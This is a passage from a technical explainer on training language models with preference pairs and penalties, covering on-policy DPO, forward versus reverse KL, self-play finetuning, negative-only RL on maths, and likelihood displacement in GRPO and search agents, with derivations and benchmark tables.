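| On-policy DPO or IPO | Yes | Yes | 0.92 (0.01) | 1.0 (0.0) | 0.0 (0.0) |

On-policy DPO or IPO was best or joint best in every column. Whether penalising answers or using the model's own samples mattered more depended on the task. In the bandit problem, RWR with fresh samples beat IPO on fixed data, but in Min Length, DPO on fixed data did far better than RWR. On-policy sampling did not improve DPO's results in Min Length, but it cut training time from 1.3 hours to 0.4. The Skew Length results for the first three methods are too noisy to rank.

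On-policy methods must also score their new samples. In the language-model experiments, they did this with a reward model trained on the same preference data that DPO used directly, so they had no extra human judgements. Tajwar and colleagues did not study how the reward model's quality affects the results, and a poor reward model could presumably cancel the benefit.

### Forward and reverse KL

Tajwar and colleagues explain both benefits by saying that on-policy sampling and penalties are "mode-seeking", while SFT is "mode-covering". A mode is a peak in a distribution. The terms come from two ways of measuring the distance between a target distribution $q$ and a model $p$:

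$$\text{forward: } D_{\text{KL}}(q \,\|\, p) = \sum_i q_i \log\frac{q_i}{p_i}, \qquad \text{reverse: } D_{\text{KL}}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_i p_i \log\frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

Forward KL averages over the target's outputs, so it is large when the model assigns low probability to outputs that are likely under the target. Reverse KL averages over the model's own outputs, so it is large when the model often produces outputs that are unlikely under the target. In this invented example, A and B are good answers and C is a bad one.

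| | A | B | C | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.02 | | |
| Model that commits to A | 0.96 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 1.24 | 0.58 |
| Model that spreads evenly | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.32 | 0.68 |

The model that spreads its probability is much closer to the target by forward KL, even though a third of its answers are bad. Reverse KL is slightly lower for the model that concentrates its probability on A, even though that model almost never produces B.

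If a model can represent the target exactly, minimising either divergence eventually leads to the same place. Tajwar and colleagues therefore look at what happens on the way there, assuming that every option has its own freely adjustable logit. One training step with step size $\eta$ changes the logits by

$$\text{forward: } \eta\,(q_i - p_i), \qquad \text{reverse: } \eta\, p_i\Big[\log\frac{q_i}{p_i} + D_{\text{KL}}(p \,\|\, q)\Big]$$

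Suppose the model gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3, and the targets are 0.45, 0.45 and 0.1. In units of $\eta$, a forward step changes the logits by −0.15, +0.35 and −0.20, while a reverse step changes them by +0.04, +0.19 and −0.22. The reverse step takes probability from C, the bad answer, and gives some of it to A, which is already above its target. It also raises the logit of B, which is below its target, only about half as much as the forward step does.

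Tajwar and colleagues use these formulas to prove that reverse KL moves probability more aggressively than forward KL, but only under certain conditions. Suppose two options are equally likely now and have target probabilities of 0.4 and 0.1. Reverse KL separates them faster only if their current probability is above about 0.22. If both are at 0.01, a forward step separates them about 20 times as fast, because the reverse step is multiplied by $p_i$.

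This is hard to reconcile with the experiments, in which on-policy methods had their biggest advantage when good answers were rare, because a reverse-KL step is weakest in that case. The limit on filtered samples seems a better explanation. A forward-KL step towards the best possible model requires samples from that model, and SFT in these experiments had only samples from the reference model.

### Are penalties really mode-seeking?

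The link between reinforcement learning and reverse KL is the strongest part of the argument. The RLHF objective equals a constant minus $\beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi^*)$, where $\pi^*$ is the model that maximises the objective. This holds for any reward function, but only if the objective includes the KL penalty. Tajwar and colleagues extend the result to on-policy RWR, but their proof assumes that RWR optimises the same objective.

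They show that the loss for SFT on reference samples with non-negative weights is a forward KL, up to a constant and a factor for each prompt. The target is the reference distribution multiplied by the weights and rescaled to sum to one. This target is $\pi^*$ when the weight is $e^{r/\beta}$, as in RWR, but not with other weights, such as those that keep only the best of N samples.

The result for penalties is much weaker. It guarantees only that, for any model, some dataset exists on which adding a penalty widens the margin at least as much as leaving it out. For a small step on one pair, the penalty changes the growth of the margin by

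$$d_r\big(\|g_r\|^2 - \langle g_c, g_r\rangle\big)$$

where $g_c$ and $g_r$ are the gradients of the chosen and rejected log-likelihoods and $d_r$ is the weight on the penalty. Averaged over the model's own samples, $\langle g_c, g_r\rangle$ is zero, so at least one possible rejected response must make this expression non-negative. Nothing in the proof shows that the rejected responses in a real dataset do so. For example, if $\|g_c\|^2$ is 9, $\|g_r\|^2$ is 4 and the dot product is 5, the margin grows by 4 without the penalty and by only 3 with a penalty of equal weight.

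The second part of the lemma states that a penalty makes the chosen response more likely than it would be without one. It assumes that $\langle g_c, g_r\rangle$ is zero or negative on average, but Chen, Wu and colleagues reported that this product is typically positive in finetuning. Neither part is about the mode, the model's most likely answer. Penalising an unlikely answer does tend to move probability to the mode, but this is the squeezing effect, which helps only if the mode is a good answer.

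The term "mode-seeking" has several meanings. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026), a mathematical survey, calls an estimated distribution mode-seeking when it gives positive probability to fewer outcomes than the true distribution does. By that definition, a language model is never strictly mode-seeking, because a softmax gives every response some probability.

### Penalising everything the model writes

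Training against a model's own samples might seem bound to push the model away from its current behaviour. But if every sample gets the same penalty, the pushes cancel on average:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big] = \sum_y \nabla_\theta\, \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \nabla_\theta \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \nabla_\theta 1 = 0$$

Suppose a model has two possible answers, a common one with probability 0.9 and a rare one with probability 0.1, and the trainer penalises each answer it samples. Nine times in ten, the sample is the common answer, and the penalty lowers that answer's logit by 0.1 times the step size. One time in ten, the sample is the rare answer, and the penalty raises the common answer's logit by 0.9 times the step size. The average change is zero. If the trainer penalises only the common answer when it is sampled, that answer's logit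 falls by an average of 0.09 times the step size.

Only differences in score can therefore move the distribution in a consistent direction. The same reasoning applies to raising likelihoods, so SFT on a model's unfiltered samples does not change the model on average, and neither does a first DPO step from the reference model on randomly labelled pairs of its own samples. This may partly explain why Yan and colleagues saw the smallest drop in rejected likelihoods when the model had written both responses in each pair.

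The pushes cancel only on average, and only if the samples are fresh. After one training step, the old samples no longer follow the model's distribution, and in a small batch the pushes rarely cancel exactly. Penalties on text from another source don't cancel even on average.

### Self-play finetuning

*Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models* (Chen, Deng and colleagues, 2024) introduced self-play finetuning (SPIN), which penalises the model's own samples without scoring them. SPIN uses the expert responses from an SFT dataset as the chosen responses and has the model generate the rejected ones. The loss has the same form as DPO's, with a parameter $\lambda$ in place of $\beta$. At the start of each iteration, the current model generates new rejected responses and becomes the reference model.

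At the first step of an iteration, every pair has the same weight and the rejected responses come from the current model, so by the zero-gradient argument the penalties cancel on average. The expected update is then the SFT update on the expert responses, multiplied by $\lambda/2$. Once the model has moved, the penalties no longer cancel, and they push it further from its earlier version. The loss also reduces the weight on pairs that the model already separates well, which SFT does not do.

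Chen and colleagues prove that SPIN has nothing left to change once the model's distribution matches that of the expert responses. If the two differ, some value of $\lambda$ exists for which the current model is not the best solution. The proof assumes that the model can represent the expert distribution exactly. They also show that if training minimises the loss fully in each iteration, the next model is

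$$\pi_{t+1}(y \mid x) \propto \pi_t(y \mid x)\left(\frac{p_{\text{data}}(y \mid x)}{\pi_t(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\lambda}$$

Suppose the model gives two answers probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, while experts use each half the time. With $\lambda = 1$, the model matches the experts after one iteration. With $\lambda = 2$, it moves to 0.67 and 0.33, then gets closer with each iteration. With $\lambda = 0.5$, it overshoots to 0.2 and 0.8, then returns to 0.8 and 0.2. With smaller values, each overshoot is larger than the last. Real training stops well short of the exact minimum, so small values may still work. But the formula supports Chen and colleagues' advice to raise $\lambda$ for stability as the model approaches the data.

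Chen and colleagues started with a 7-billion-parameter model that Hugging Face had already finetuned on UltraChat200k, a set of dialogues, and ran SPIN on 50,000 of the same prompts. The model's average score on six benchmarks rose from 58.14 to 63.16 over four iterations, with gains of 2.66 points in the first, 1.32 in the second, and less in each of the others. Second and third passes of SFT over the full dataset added no more than 1%. After two iterations, the SPIN model scored higher than one trained from the same checkpoint with DPO on about 62,000 pairs judged by GPT-4.

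So an SFT dataset can hold useful information that repeated SFT doesn't extract. SPIN needs no preference labels, but here it still learned from a stronger model's answers, because OpenAI's models had written the UltraChat dialogues.

A later test was less favourable. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Triplets Better Than Pairs*, ran SPIN from the same starting model and averaged ten benchmarks:

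| Training | Average score |
|---|---|
| Starting model | 38.56 |
| SFT on 50,000 expert responses | 40.65 |
| SFT on 200,000 expert responses | 42.01 |
| SPIN with 50,000 expert responses, first iteration | 40.07 |
| SPIN, third iteration (its best) | 41.14 |
| SPIN, fifth iteration | 40.62 |

At its best, SPIN was only half a point ahead of SFT trained on the same number of expert responses. Between its third and fifth iterations, it kept improving at following instructions but lost about four points on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. The two papers used different benchmarks, which probably explains some of the disagreement about further SFT.

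Wang, Sun and colleagues attribute the decline to the loss of a training signal. When the model's response is identical to the expert's, the two terms in the loss cancel and the pair has no effect. They conclude that any model is then optimal and that training becomes unstable. This is right for identical responses, but if only the distributions match, the loss is still lowest when the model stays unchanged, as in Chen and colleagues' theorem. Individual pairs would still push the model in random directions, which could also degrade it.

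T-SPIN adds a second comparison, between the latest samples and samples from the initial model, which still provides a training signal when the first comparison's signal weakens. It also drops the reference model, and reached 43.47 after five iterations. *SPACE* (2025) addresses the same instability by separating the loss terms for expert and generated responses, so that the loss no longer depends only on the gap between them.

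### When a response rises under DPO

With scored pairs, whether DPO makes a response more likely depends on which responses it is paired with. In *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, Kim, Bai and colleagues (2025) prove that one gradient step makes a response more likely if its true winning probability is higher than its implied winning probability, and less likely if it is lower. The true winning probability is the chance that a judge prefers the response to the one it is paired with, averaged over its pairings in the data. The implied winning probability is the same average, but with each chance computed from the model by DPO's formula, $\sigma(\beta m)$, where $m$ is the margin relative to the reference model.

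When training starts from the reference model, every implied probability is 50%. A response that wins 70% of its comparisons therefore gains at first, and stops gaining when its implied probability of winning reaches 70%. A mediocre response would gain if its opponents were mostly worse and lose if they were mostly better. The size of the change also depends on how often the response appears in the data, which is one reason to include more good responses.

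The theorem treats each response as if it had its own parameter. It also implies that a response absent from the data keeps its probability, which can't be exactly true of a softmax. In the earlier four-token example, training with B chosen and D rejected lowered A's probability from 0.60 to 0.43, although A was neither chosen nor rejected.

Kim and colleagues found that the prediction held when they trained on a single pair: the chosen response became more likely and the rejected one less likely. But a response similar in meaning to the chosen one also became more likely, and when they trained on a full dataset, many chosen responses became less likely. They attribute this partly to correlations between responses. The theorem is therefore a better guide to which changes lower the loss than to what happens when a real network is trained.

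Another of their results gives a stronger reason to use the model's own answers. DPO constrains only the relative likelihoods of responses in the dataset. A model could halve the probability of every response in the dataset for a prompt and move the freed probability to any other text without changing its loss. If the dataset comes from other models, training may never penalise the text that became more likely. With online DPO, a bad answer that has become common is likely to appear in a later pair, where a judge can reject it.

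### Own answers or someone else's?

Comparisons of on-policy and off-policy pairs have had mixed results. In *Earlier Tokens Contribute More* (2025), every DPO variant tested did better with on-policy data. Variants without a reference model were unstable on off-policy data, and some made the model worse. But the reward model that picked the on-policy pairs favoured long answers, and the resulting models were more verbose, which may have helped them in some evaluations.

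*InCo-DPO* (2025) found an exception. Mistral-Base did considerably better when trained on pairs written by Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, a much stronger model, than on its own pairs, even after adjusting for length. The proposed reason is that the stronger model's responses had much higher rewards. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2-9B-it, which were already instruction-tuned, on-policy pairs worked better. A weak model may have too few good answers of its own to learn from.

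The benefit of on-policy data may also depend on the task. *SIMPLEMIX* (2025) kept the algorithm fixed and changed only the source of the data. On-policy data helped mainly on tasks with objectively right answers, such as mathematics, and made little difference on open-ended ones, such as creative writing. This may be because mathematical errors are specific to the model that makes them, so another model's mistakes are a poorer guide to what needs fixing.

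There is also evidence that off-policy responses tend to be unlikely under the model being trained. *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* (2025) compared on-policy and off-policy responses to 2,000 UltraFeedback prompts, and every starting model assigned higher probabilities to its own responses. Off-policy rejected responses are therefore more likely to cause squeezing.

Most of these comparisons change the chosen and rejected responses together, so they can't show whether the rejected ones in particular must be the model's own. The Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3 datasets suggest they don't have to be. Lambert links these datasets to an idea called Delta Learning, which holds that the difference in quality between the two responses matters more than which models wrote them. Around the release of Tülu 3 in 2024, the prevailing view was that some of the responses should come from the model being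 trained. The newer approach works, but that doesn't mean it works better than using the model's own mistakes.

Cost often determines whether developers use the model's own answers. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) notes that fully online methods need a judge throughout training. It describes a cheaper compromise in which developers generate one batch of the model's own responses in advance and mix it with existing data. *OffSeeker* (2026), which trains research agents, uses only the model's own attempts but collects them once, after SFT. It pairs the two best attempts at each task with the two worst, which gave about 21,000 pairs after filtering.

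According to Lambert, several comparisons have found that DPO performs slightly worse than reinforcement learning, but developers still use DPO widely because it is simple and because the data often matter more than the algorithm. *Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025) also accepts that online training may often do better, but argues that offline methods remain worth developing.

### Should SFT and preference training reach the same optimum?

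Tajwar and colleagues point out that the methods they compared all aim, in theory, for the same best model. Reaching it would take unlimited computation and data that cover every possible response. RWR needs that coverage because, although its weights make $\pi^*$ the target, they have no effect on good responses missing from the samples.

SFT on expert responses instead targets the distribution of those responses. This distribution matches the RLHF optimum $\pi^*$ only if the experts write each response with the probability $\pi^*$ gives it. If an expert writes in many styles, some of which judges like less, SFT and RLHF would produce different models even with unlimited data.

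Wang and colleagues argue for a closer connection in *Implicit Reward as the Bridge*. They show that SFT, like DPO, can be seen as a search over reward functions, each paired with its optimal model. They obtain the ordinary SFT loss by measuring the mismatch between the model and the expert data with total variation, a distance based on absolute differences in probability. The step that produces the loss is valid only for rewards between −½ and ½, a limit that SFT does not enforce.

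Even without that difficulty, training on expert responses and training on preference pairs can lead to different models, though both search the same space. Any model that gives every response some probability is optimal for some reward, since one can define the reward as $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$. The space therefore includes nearly every model that either method could produce, good or bad.

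Wang and colleagues found that a lower learning rate during SFT improved the model after DPO, in one case raising its win rate from 15.6% to 21.5%. The SFT model is both DPO's starting point and its reference model, so changing SFT changes both.

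## Can a model learn from penalties on its own wrong answers alone?

In mathematics, penalties alone can improve a model almost as much as full reinforcement learning, at least for a while and when the model already gets many answers right. This is easiest to test on tasks where a program can compare each final answer with the known solution and give a reward of +1 or −1, a method called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). RLVR needs no reward model, and the trainer can switch off either the positive or the negative updates.

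### Splitting the reward in two

Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, split the RLVR loss for a prompt into two terms:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{PSR}} = -\sum_{y\ \text{right}} \pi_\theta(y \mid x), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{NSR}} = \sum_{y\ \text{wrong}} \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

Positive sample reinforcement (PSR) trains a model only on its right answers, making them more likely, while negative sample reinforcement (NSR) trains it only on its wrong answers, making them less likely. Both sample fresh answers from the model during training.

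They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Qwen3-4B on the 7,500 training problems of MATH, a set of competition-style questions, with eight sampled answers per problem. The main measure was Pass@k, the proportion of problems for which at least one of k attempts is right. To estimate it, they sampled $n$ answers to each problem, counted the $c$ right ones, and averaged

$$1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

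over the problems. If 16 of 256 answers to a problem are right, for example, its Pass@1 is 6.25% and its Pass@8 is about 41%. Pass@1 shows how reliable a model is, while Pass@256 shows which problems it can solve at all.

The table gives results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the MATH test set and on AIME 2025, a harder competition. Weighted-REINFORCE uses both kinds of update but multiplies the positive ones by 0.1.

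| Training | MATH Pass@1 | Pass@16 | Pass@256 | AIME Pass@1 | Pass@16 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2 | 91.6 | 96.9 | 6.1 | 22.2 | 46.7 |
| PPO | 76.6 | 91.7 | 96.3 | 8.5 | 26.6 | 43.3 |
| GRPO | 76.3 | 90.6 | 95.5 | 10.3 | 28.4 | 50.0 |
| PSR only | 74.1 | 86.2 | 91.2 | 11.6 | 21.7 | 43.3 |
| NSR only | 75.7 | 92.4 | 96.9 | 10.0 | 29.3 | 53.3 |
| Weighted-REINFORCE | 76.6 | 92.4 | 96.7 | 10.6 | 29.7 | 56.7 |

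NSR never directly raised the probability of a right answer, yet its Pass@1 on MATH came within a point of PPO's. PSR also improved Pass@1, but it did worse than the untrained model when allowed more attempts, starting at k = 4 on MATH and k = 16 on AIME. The model's entropy, which measures how spread out its predictions are, dropped quickly under PSR and stayed near its starting level under NSR.

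The Pass@256 results are modest. On MATH and a third benchmark, AMC23, NSR only matched the untrained model, so it made the model more reliable without letting it solve more problems. AIME 2025 has only 30 problems, so the gain from 46.7 to 53.3 amounts to two more problems solved.

The contrast was more striking with Qwen3-4B, which has a "thinking" mode, in which it reasons at length before answering, and a non-thinking mode, which Zhu and colleagues used for training. In non-thinking mode, NSR brought Pass@1 on MATH to 94.0 and GRPO brought it to 93.9, close to the 94.5 that the original model reaches when thinking. PSR failed to bring out the ability the model shows when thinking, and made it worse on MATH and AMC23.

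### Why two losses with the same gradient gave different models

Zhu and colleagues explain these results at the level of single tokens. If $k$ is a sampled token in a wrong answer, they find that an NSR step changes the logits in proportion to

$$\Delta a_k \propto -p_k(1 - p_k), \qquad \Delta a_i \propto p_i\, p_k \quad (i \neq k)$$

and a PSR step on a right answer does the reverse. They draw three conclusions. A token that is almost certain, such as a routine piece of grammar, barely changes when it appears in a wrong answer, because $1 - p_k$ is small. The other tokens' logits rise in proportion to their current probabilities, so the model turns to alternatives it already considered plausible. And once the model stops making mistakes on a problem, NSR stops changing it.

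Apart from the extra factor $p_k$, this is the penalty that causes the squeezing effect. That factor would make penalties on unlikely tokens negligible, but it is largely absent from the training loss, which divides each token's probability by its probability when it was sampled. NSR is still protected from severe squeezing because it penalises only what the model writes, and the model seldom writes very unlikely tokens.

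The token-level account also omits that the negative sign is partly a matter of convention, as it is with a baseline. The probabilities of right and wrong answers sum to one, so $\mathcal{L}_{\text{NSR}} = 1 + \mathcal{L}_{\text{PSR}}$, and the two losses have exactly the same gradient. The implementation also clips updates and averages over tokens, so the match there is only approximate. The large differences in the table must therefore come mostly from estimating that gradient with a limited number of samples.

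If a model always solves a problem, using either of two methods with equal probability, NSR has nothing to penalise and leaves the model unchanged. PSR raises the probability of whichever method the model sampled, and one update with a step size of 1 moves the probabilities from 0.5 each to 0.73 and 0.27. These updates cancel on average over fresh samples, but a real run can drift towards one method and stay there, particularly if it takes several steps on each batch.

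Weighted-REINFORCE fits this reading, because giving the positive updates a weight of 0.1 changes the size of the expected gradient but not its direction. The variant mainly changes which samples supply the training signal. It matched PPO's Pass@1 on MATH and was best or joint best on AIME at every k above 1. These experiments are good practical evidence for relying more on wrong answers, but they don't show that a model learns something different from wrong answers than from right ones.

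### Where penalties alone stop working

Models trained with NSR began to lose accuracy when Zhu and colleagues continued training for hundreds of steps, while models trained with Weighted-REINFORCE did not. They tested only Qwen models, which are unusually strong at mathematics for their size.

Later tests were less favourable. *Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) found that training on only right or only wrong answers harmed reasoning, and the harm grew as training continued. On Qwen2.5-7B-Math, negative-only training only matched the Pass@32 of DAPO, a variant of GRPO. In *Mirage or Method?* (2025), 300 steps of negative-only training worked when the model was already strong at the task, but positive-only training did better when the model was weak, as on logic puzzles. Negative-only training still kept the weak model's answers varied, but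 this evidently did not improve its results.

One likely reason is noise. If a model gets a problem right 1% of the time, 99 of every 100 samples are wrong. Penalising one of them lowers that answer's logit by nearly the full step size but raises the right answer's logit by only a hundredth of it. Most of the training therefore moves probability among wrong answers. If the model never gets the problem right, the penalties cancel out on average and the model learns nothing from them.

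Formal proofs are an extreme case because few of the texts a model could write are valid proofs. Yang (2026) reports in *ANCORA* that the output format of Kimina-Prover, a 72-billion-parameter model trained with GRPO, collapsed early in training, and that its developers responded by randomly discarding some samples with negative advantages. Yang suspects that when valid outputs are rare, the penalties concentrate on a few common kinds of invalid output.

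Negative-only training is appealing for another reason when a check can find errors but can't confirm that an answer is right. For example, a check for two classes in one room catches timetables that are certainly wrong, but a timetable that passes may still be useless. *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026) proposes training only on the failures in such cases, because failing a check is much stronger evidence than passing it. But by the argument above, penalising failures has the same effect on average as rewarding passes, so it can't by itself stop a model from learning wrong answers that pass the checks.

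### Penalties on answers that are mostly right

Penalties can also hold back the right answers. Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization*, call this lazy likelihood displacement. It occurs when training improves the objective but the log-likelihood of a right answer $y^+$ rises too little or falls:

$$\ell_{\text{after}}(y^+) < \ell_{\text{before}}(y^+) + \varepsilon$$

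where $\varepsilon$ is a small constant, zero or above. Ordinary likelihood displacement requires a fall, whereas this definition also covers a very small rise.

To measure it, they sampled eight answers to a question, took a single GRPO step on them, and recorded the average change in the log-likelihood of the right ones. They reset the model before each question and skipped questions where all eight answers were right or all were wrong. With a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model on AIME problems, the right answers became less likely for a considerable share of the questions. With two Qwen models on MATH, the right answers became only very slightly more likely for many questions. Without the negative updates, the rises were much larger, often several times as large.

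The worst-affected questions tended to have wrong answers that were nearly right. One question was how many of the primes below 30 are odd. A wrong answer listed the primes correctly and set out the right method, but its list of odd numbers stopped at 27, so it missed 29 and gave 8 instead of 9. In another case, the answer was right but in the wrong format. GRPO gives every token in such an answer the same negative advantage, so it also penalises correct steps that the right answers share.

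The theory extends Razin and colleagues' analysis of DPO to groups of answers. A penalty on token $k'$ of a wrong answer holds back the right answers more when

$$s_{k'} = \sum_{i}\sum_{k} \alpha_{k,k'}\, \langle h_{i,k}, h_{k'} \rangle$$

is large. The sum runs over every token $k$ of every right answer $i$, the vectors $h$ are the hidden embeddings at those positions, and $\alpha_{k,k'}$ measures how similar the prediction errors are at the two positions. GRPO's scaling matters as well. If six of eight answers are right, each wrong answer has an advantage of −1.73 and each right one only 0.58, so a single wrong answer gets the heaviest penalty on questions the model mostly gets right.

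A score computed from these sums predicted which questions would have the smallest likelihood gains. For one of the Qwen models, six of the ten highest-scoring questions were also among the ten with the smallest gains, compared with about two in ten for a random ranking.

The proposed remedy, negative token hidden reward (NTHR), calculates $s_{k'}$ for each token of a wrong answer and reduces the penalty on tokens above a threshold. In the single-step test, removing the penalty from those tokens increased the gain in right-answer likelihood on every question. Sparing the same number of random tokens helped only modestly. Deng, Ren and colleagues then ran full training and averaged accuracy over five mathematics benchmarks:

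| Model | Before training | GRPO | GRPO with NTHR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct | 9.46 | 11.72 | 12.66 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 23.06 | 26.96 | 28.48 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 19.10 | 41.14 | 41.94 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, harder training data | 19.10 | 37.80 | 39.60 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 31.36 | 33.88 | 36.30 |

The gains are all in the same direction, but the models gave only one answer per problem and some of the benchmarks are very small. For Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on the standard data, solving one more AIME problem accounts for about 0.7 points of the 0.8-point gain.

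However, training that model on right answers alone gave an average score of 39.84, 1.3 points below GRPO, even though removing the penalties usually makes the sampled right answers more likely. The likelihood of a few sampled right answers is evidently a poor guide to accuracy, since a model can also improve by making other right answers more likely or by avoiding mistakes.

### How search agents collapse

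The side effect looks more serious in models that use tools, such as search agents, which write a query, read the results, perhaps search again, and then answer. When such agents are trained with GRPO, their reward often collapses to zero. In *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2025) attribute this collapse to lazy likelihood displacement.

In their runs with Qwen2.5 models, the likelihood of right answers stayed flat at first while the reward rose. In the run they describe in most detail, this likelihood fell slowly from about step 60 to step 120 while the reward kept rising. It then dropped sharply, the gradients exploded, and the run failed. They call the last phase a "death spiral", in which less likely answers produce larger prediction errors, which make the next penalties more damaging.

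Wrong answers in this setting often begin well. By step 140, the first search in about 60% of wrong answers retrieved the same documents as a search in a right answer. GRPO penalised these good searches because of what came later. The likelihood of the first search fell faster than that of the second step. Search results also contain text unlike the model's own, which lowers the likelihood of what the model writes next.

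Their remedy, LLDS, adds a loss term for answers whose advantage is zero or positive. If the total likelihood of a search or an answer has fallen since sampling, the term penalises the tokens that fell:

$$\lambda \sum_k \max\big(0,\ \ell_{\text{old}}(y_k) - \ell_\theta(y_k)\big)$$

up to a normalising factor. With $\lambda = 0.01$, collapse moved from about step 200 to step 220. With $\lambda = 0.2$, it did not happen. Average accuracy over seven question-answering benchmarks rose from 0.336 to 0.441 for Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and from 0.396 to 0.483 for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The GRPO scores come from the best checkpoint before collapse, so the comparison isn't with a broken model.

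This is strong evidence that the fix works but weaker evidence for the proposed cause. A term that keeps likelihoods from falling also limits how much training can change the model, which might stabilise training whatever the original cause. PPO also penalises bad answers but is comparatively stable on these tasks, so negative updates can't be the whole cause. PPO estimates a separate advantage for each token, so it may avoid penalising a good first search when the final answer is wrong. *Negative Advantages Is a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) keeps GRPO for search agents but weakens the penalties.

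### Do penalties steer a whole training run?

Most of the explanations so far concern a single update. Over thousands of updates, the model and its samples change, and positive and negative updates interact. In *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning*, Wang and colleagues tried to follow the two kinds of update separately through training, using a method they call endpoint probing.

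They first train a model to the end and record its answers to a set of held-out prompts. These answers are the endpoints. They then return to earlier checkpoints and ask whether each part of the update would have made the endpoints more likely. If $\mathcal{L}_{\text{end}}$ is the SFT loss on the endpoints, the score for one part of the training loss is

$$\delta = \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{end}} \cdot \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{part}}$$

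A positive score means a small step on that part moves the model towards its final answers. Because gradients add, the scores for the positive and negative parts sum to the score for the whole update. In checks on one DPO run and one PPO run, the score almost perfectly tracked the actual change after one step.

Their example of training on penalties alone was negative preference optimization (NPO), a method for making a model forget particular information. NPO keeps only the rejected half of a DPO-style loss:

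$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{NPO}} = -\frac{2}{\beta}\, \mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(-\beta\,(\ell_\theta(y_r) - \ell_{\text{ref}}(y_r))\big)\big]$$

A response's log-likelihood has no lower limit, and simply minimising it can wreck the model. NPO weights each penalty by $2\sigma(\beta(\ell_\theta - \ell_{\text{ref}}))$, which starts at 1 and shrinks as the response becomes less likely. With $\beta = 0.1$, the weight is 0.24 once the log-likelihood has fallen by 20.

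| Training | Positive part | Negative part |
|---|---|---|
| NPO | None | Towards the endpoints throughout |
| DPO, prompts like the training data | Towards | No clear direction |
| DPO, prompts from another dataset | Towards early, away later | Away early, towards later |
| PPO | Towards | Away |
| GRPO | Towards | Away |

The NPO result comes from Llama models with 1 and 3 billion parameters that were trained to forget 200 invented facts. The models were trained only with penalties, so the penalties had to lead to the final answers somehow. It is more informative that the penalties pointed towards those answers at every checkpoint, although the alignment weakened towards the end.

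In DPO, the positive updates and the penalties swapped roles on prompts from another dataset. Wang and colleagues tested whether a part with a negative score was harmful by removing the penalties early in training in some runs and the positive updates late in training in others. Both changes lowered the model's win rate. Evidently, a part can help even while it pushes the model away from where it ends up, perhaps by keeping the other part from going too far.

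In PPO, the two parts nearly cancelled, leaving a total score slightly below zero. They also opposed each other in GRPO on function calling, simulated customer service and mathematics, although the total score varied. Wang and colleagues suggest that the penalties keep the model exploring alternatives.

On-policy sampling alone doesn't explain the difference from DPO. When DPO used fresh pairs from the current model, the parts still swapped roles much as before. In on-policy distillation, where a student model writes the text and a teacher model's probabilities determine what becomes more or less likely, the negative part pointed towards the endpoints throughout. Each result comes from a single run.

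A one-step account such as Ren and Sutherland's may correctly describe where one penalty moves probability in a given context, but these findings show that we cannot infer from it where a series of combined updates will end. Early in DPO, following the penalties alone would have led away from the model's eventual answers to unfamiliar prompts.

The score treats the final answers as the target, whether or not they are good. It also measures only the immediate effect of an update, although in PPO and GRPO an update also changes which answers the model samples next. A score near zero could reflect useful exploration, wasted effort or noise.

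The opposite signs in GRPO may also be partly due to how they were measured. The earlier argument implies that, with rewards of 0 and 1 and fresh samples, both parts push towards right answers on average for any one question. In the mathematics experiment, however, the trainer sampled at a low temperature and cut off unlikely tokens, so the samples overrepresented outputs that were already likely. Raising the probability of such samples makes the most likely tokens even more likely, and penalising them does the reverse. The endpoints consisted of the final model's most likely tokens, so the positive part could score well and the negative part badly for this reason alone. Wang and colleagues repeated the DPO analysis with randomly sampled endpoints and found the same pattern, but did not report this check for GRPO.

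They also used the results to design training schedules. For DPO, they gradually shifted weight from the positive part to the negative part. On Qwen3-1.7B, models trained with several of these schedules won 84% to 88% of comparisons with the SFT model, compared with 72% for ordinary DPO. These win rates were not corrected for answer length. The evidence from PPO and GRPO is harder to interpret. In function calling, the selected schedule weakened the penalties by at most 0.1%, which seems too little to explain a better score.

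### Which wrong answers are worth penalising?

In experiments from 2026, penalising nearly right answers mostly worked better than penalising only hopeless ones, even though nearly right answers cause the most lazy likelihood displacement. This is in line with Hamdan and Yuret's finding that plausible wrong options made the best training data.

*Cross-Behavior Policy Optimization* (2026) compared two kinds of wrong answer while keeping the right answers fixed. Wrong answers in a readable format raised average accuracy by 1.64 points and Pass@32 by 2.22. Answers too malformed for the checker to read changed the results by only 0.03 and 0.10 points. One wrong answer per prompt helped, but adding a second lowered accuracy by 0.45 points and Pass@32 by 1.70.

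In *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal*, Di, Han and colleagues (2026) used GRPO to train a model, rewarding it for well-formatted, coherent solutions that reached a wrong answer. They then used these solutions as the rejected responses in DPO, with each target model's own right answers as the chosen ones. The target models had already been through reinforcement learning. The table shows averages recomputed from the seven benchmark scores.

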